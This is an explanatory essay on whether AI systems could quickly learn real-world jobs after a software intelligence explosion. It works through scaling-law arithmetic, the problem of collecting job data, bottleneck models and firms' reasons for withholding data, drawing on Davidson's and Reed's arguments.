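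Skill learned in simulation has carried over to a physical robot hand. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained a network in simulation while varying the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties over increasingly wide ranges. No fixed way of moving the fingers worked in all these conditions, so the network, which had a memory, learned to use its first few movements to work out how the current hand and cube behaved. In effect, it had learned a learning method, and this method also worked on the real hand.

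| What the researchers developed | Where they developed it | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for learning | Atari games | Other video games |
| A language model's reasoning | Three-card poker | Written questions |
| A controller that adapts as it moves | A simulated hand | A real hand with the same task |

The hand used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and it still failed four times in five on the hardest scrambles. It adapted to a new version of a task it had practised, while Davidson's argument requires a method that can learn a different job. Researchers could test this by developing a method entirely on digital tasks, giving it the roughly 20 hours of practice a teenager needs to learn to drive, and seeing whether it could drive a real car.

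### How far behind people are today's models?

Patel estimates in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

This comparison leaves out most of what people learn from. Patel estimates that counting sights, sounds and other sensations would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could reduce the gap to a factor of a few hundred. He doesn't think sensation explains the difference, because blind or deaf people are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution makes up for the missing training data, since the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes.

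Another possibility is that the brain learns from less data because it is bigger. It has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He says that making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs only about tenfold. We can check this with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

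L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text isn't fully predictable. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less data. The best split is where the benefit of the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the lost data:

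α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

At that point, the error due to limited size is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.82, of the error due to limited data. If limited data adds 0.17 to the total, limited size adds 0.14, and together they add 0.31. An infinitely large model has no error due to size, so it can have 0.31 of error due to data and still predict text equally well. The reduction in data is:

(0.31 ÷ 0.17)^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

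The starting size doesn't matter, because the ratio of the two errors is the same for every model with the best split. Most of the saving comes early:

| Size of model | Data needed for the same error |
|---|---|
| Best size for the budget | All of it |
| 20 times larger | 1/4.5 |
| 100 times larger | 1/6 |
| Infinitely large | 1/8.5 |

Patel's claim therefore holds for a model with the best split and doesn't depend much on the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found errors in the published fit, but its own constants give a saving of about 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula with α equal to β, and its constants also give 7.1.

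Many current models don't have the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies deliberately train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has more to gain from being larger. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the original formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 55 times less data. That reduction is much larger than Patel's factor of ten, but it would close only a small part of a 50,000-fold gap.

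The formula describes one way of training on web text. A better method would have different constants, so the formula can't be used to predict how much methods could improve. It also assumes that the model sees each piece of text once, although *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that using the same text up to four times works almost as well as new text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it, and an infinite model is infinitely far beyond those budgets.

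Most importantly for Davidson's argument, the formula applies to training from scratch. A trained model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example, much as a programmer who knows several languages can quickly learn another. Neither the formula nor this example shows how much more data such a model would need to learn a whole job.

### Would automated researchers find a better method?

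People learn from little data, so a learning method that needs little data must be possible. Davidson lists several ways researchers could find one: improve training itself, help models learn better from material they have just read, have a model generate extra practice from a small amount of real data, or look for an entirely new approach. He is unsure whether better training alone would be enough, but expects some combination to succeed.

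Results from games are somewhat encouraging. EfficientZero, a system that Ye and colleagues described in 2021, played each Atari game for the equivalent of about two hours and came close to the performance of an influential earlier system that had needed 500 times as much play. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead, which reduced the amount of real play it needed but required more calculation. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed, so the extra calculation would leave fewer chips for research.

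Reed doubts that language models' progress shows a similar trend. He cites analysts who attribute most of the models' efficiency gains to better data, and Davidson agrees that it is unclear how much more efficiently the models learn. Reed also told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms. The shadow evaluations partly support this, since the agents did the engineering well but held on to weak ideas. Davidson replies that a company could run an enormous number of AI researchers, which could explore many approaches at once.

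AI companies' spending may be a clue to what they expect. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that if a system that learns like a person were close, there would be little point in training skills into models one at a time. But a company might buy that training because it can sell the results now. Patel points out that inefficient training can be very profitable, since a company pays for it once and uses the skill in billions of conversations.

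### What if the data doesn't exist?

Reed thinks that even a learning method a thousand times more efficient would be no use for many jobs, because there is no relevant data to learn from yet. The internet contains a lot of writing about negotiation but few complete records of negotiations. Programming is an exception, because the code people publish is the work itself. For other jobs, he compares training on text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says language models can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but aren't much good at playing it.

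This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could master every job without leaving its data centre, but it is weaker against Davidson, who wants the company to go out and collect the data. New employees also arrive without records of the job and learn by doing it. If an AI system learned as efficiently as they do, a trial at a few workplaces might be enough. Reed would call that deployment, but it would be far smaller than the economy-wide deployment he thinks is necessary.

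He also argues that automated researchers couldn't tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems. Oh and colleagues found some support for this, since a learning rule they developed on simple puzzles did badly on harder games. But they also found a much better rule using more varied simulations and no real problems. A company could probably improve a learning method a lot in simulation before it needed real jobs to choose between the best candidates.

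Reed illustrates his view with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within minutes the other players have made his plans useless. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that emerged from a year in a data centre. The comparison shows why planning can't replace practice, but Reed plays only rarely, and someone who learned quickly and played every week would soon improve.

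### How far can language models simulate the world?

If language models could simulate a job accurately, a company might not need to collect the missing data. The researcher Herbie Bradley has asked how far language models can simulate the world.

Language models were trained on text about an enormous range of situations, so they can play a difficult client or a confused patient in more ways than a programmer could write rules for. But sceptics quoted by Transformer argue that a model can't create realistic practice for a job it hasn't learned, and that it needs realistic data to learn the job. A model that writes good advice about Dominion but plays it badly might also simulate Dominion players badly.

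Enough recordings can substitute for practice in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's system Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then trained inside that simulation, which gave it far more practice than the recordings alone could. It sometimes found diamonds in the real game, a task that takes a long series of steps, without having practised there.

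Practice in such a simulation can reveal unnoticed consequences of the recorded facts, but it can't supply facts missing from both the recordings and the model's training data. The same limit applies to simulated patients and customers. A language model playing a patient could help a new doctor practise asking questions, but it couldn't reveal an unknown side effect of a medicine.

Reed credits Bradley with the further point that jobs may change as companies start to use AI. Once a model can do an accountant's routine work, the accountant spends more time on unusual cases, so a simulation of the old job would be out of date. Bradley also warns against treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world". Anthropic already gets constant feedback from its staff and customers, so a realistic forecast has to account for how quickly that feedback would grow, and for which jobs.

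### A thousand people for four months

Davidson estimates how long it would take to collect the data if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 ≈ 333 years of experience

People often become competent at a job in less than ten years, so this would be more than 33 times the experience one person needs. An AI would have to learn skills specific to a single role by following the one person who had them, which Davidson expects to be slower.

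But 333 years of experience recorded in four-month pieces would leave out some of what happens over a career. Recordings made between June and September would miss the busiest part of an American tax accountant's year. Four months of recordings would show a manager choosing a strategy but not whether it worked. Recording more people would increase the variety of situations, but the results of their decisions would take just as long to arrive. Existing records could fill some of these gaps by linking old decisions to their outcomes, although they might not include what the person saw and thought at the time.

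Recordings, like old sales figures, show only the choices people made. An AI might learn to match people from recordings alone, but to surpass them it would need to experiment or use an accurate simulation.

Reed's estimate is longer because he doesn't expect the first recordings to be enough. He told Transformer to imagine every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He thinks the company would need months of data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and people would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't need TSMC's skills, because it keeps the stock of chips fixed, but AI systems would face similar difficulties learning other factory work.

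The two estimates differ mainly in the number of attempts. Eth and Davidson warn that training a new generation of models can take months. If each attempt took four months of recording and two months to train a model and find out what is missing, one attempt would take half a year and six would take three years. Nobody has tried this for a whole occupation, so there is little evidence about whether it would take closer to one attempt or six. The robotic laboratory that worked with GPT-5 took six rounds over six months to improve one process, though each experiment needed only about a day.

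### The part that AI can't speed up

Faster AI researchers could shorten the time between recordings but not the recordings themselves, which limits the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. In the example with six attempts, recording takes 24 of the 36 months and everything else takes 12. If AI did everything else ten times as fast, the project would take 24 + 1.2 = 25.2 months. If AI did it instantly, the project would still take 24 months, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

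To go faster, the company would have to shorten the part that takes 24 months. It could record 2,000 people for two months and get the same number of hours. It could also ask more precise questions and need fewer attempts. Both would work for a job such as answering customers' emails, where results appear within a day, but wouldn't help much where a single result takes years.

Davidson considered a similar limit in his 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where the fixed part is the supply of chips. Economists often describe such limits with this formula, here with equal weight on labour and computing:

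pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

Labour, computing and pace all start at 1. ρ measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other, and a negative ρ means each is needed to make good use of the other. If computing stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1 ÷ ρ). With ρ at −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, AI research could go at most about six times as fast as now. With ρ at −0.15, the maximum is about 100 times as fast.

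Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimate is too pessimistic for AI research. It describes what happens when a factory hires more workers, while AI researchers could also become cleverer and think faster. They could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. Even so, he gave only a 10–40% chance that software improvements over less than a year would be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power.

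Some of his reasons apply outside the data centre. For example, a cleverer researcher can learn more from each clinical trial or each week in a shop. But an AI company can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the usual size, while a doctor can't speed up a patient's illness to get a result sooner.

### Would companies share their data?

Davidson is less sure that companies would cooperate than that the data would be sufficient. A company's know-how often protects it from competitors, and this advantage would disappear if an AI company trained a model on that know-how and sold it to everyone. For this reason, firms that sell AI to businesses often promise never to train on their customers' data.

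One solution is for the AI company to pay more than the knowledge is worth to its owner, perhaps with its own shares. It could afford this if the trained model created far more value across the economy than the original firm ever could. However, an example in the notes to Davidson's Forethought essay shows how a deal could fail even when everyone would gain from it. Three companies make bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each can sell its data:

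| Companies that sell | Profit of the whole industry | Profit of those that sell | Profit of those that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 each |
| Two | $5 | $1 between them | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 each, if they share equally | – |

All three would be better off if they all sold. But once two have agreed, the third can earn $4 by refusing, because it has the only data still missing. The others can foresee this, so they may refuse too. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would remove the temptation, since a company that refused would then earn $1. Davidson doesn't know how realistic the example is. Real companies would also disagree about what their data was worth.

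He has more confidence in private arrangements, in which an AI company would train a separate version of its model on one firm's data and only that firm could use it. The firm would keep its advantage, but the AI would learn more slowly than it would from many firms' combined data. The firm would also have to trust the AI company to keep the agreement, and its employees might not want to help train their replacement.

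AI companies can get some of this knowledge without an employer's permission. According to reports cited by Davidson, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Former employees can demonstrate their skills, but they can't legally hand over a bank's records of which deals succeeded.

Even a willing firm may find its data hard to use. Some factories keep test results on paper or inside individual machines, and somebody who knows the equipment has to explain what each measurement means. AI could do much of the sorting, but it might still need that person's explanations. Privacy law is another obstacle, though Davidson doesn't expect it to be a serious one, because firms already store sensitive records with outside computing companies and could have a model trained on their own premises. He accepts that it could cause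 real delays in heavily regulated industries.

Reed concludes that owners of such data have more power than they realise and thinks they should use it. He also suggests that AI companies might avoid negotiating by running businesses themselves, one industry at a time. The companies would then own the data, but they would have to build factories, hire staff and find customers at the usual pace.

Davidson thinks competition would eventually overcome most refusals. Once one insurer used AI to cut costs, its rivals would find it hard to keep refusing. He therefore limits his guess to competitive industries, where he thinks AI could do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. A court or a public hospital wouldn't lose customers by waiting to adopt AI.
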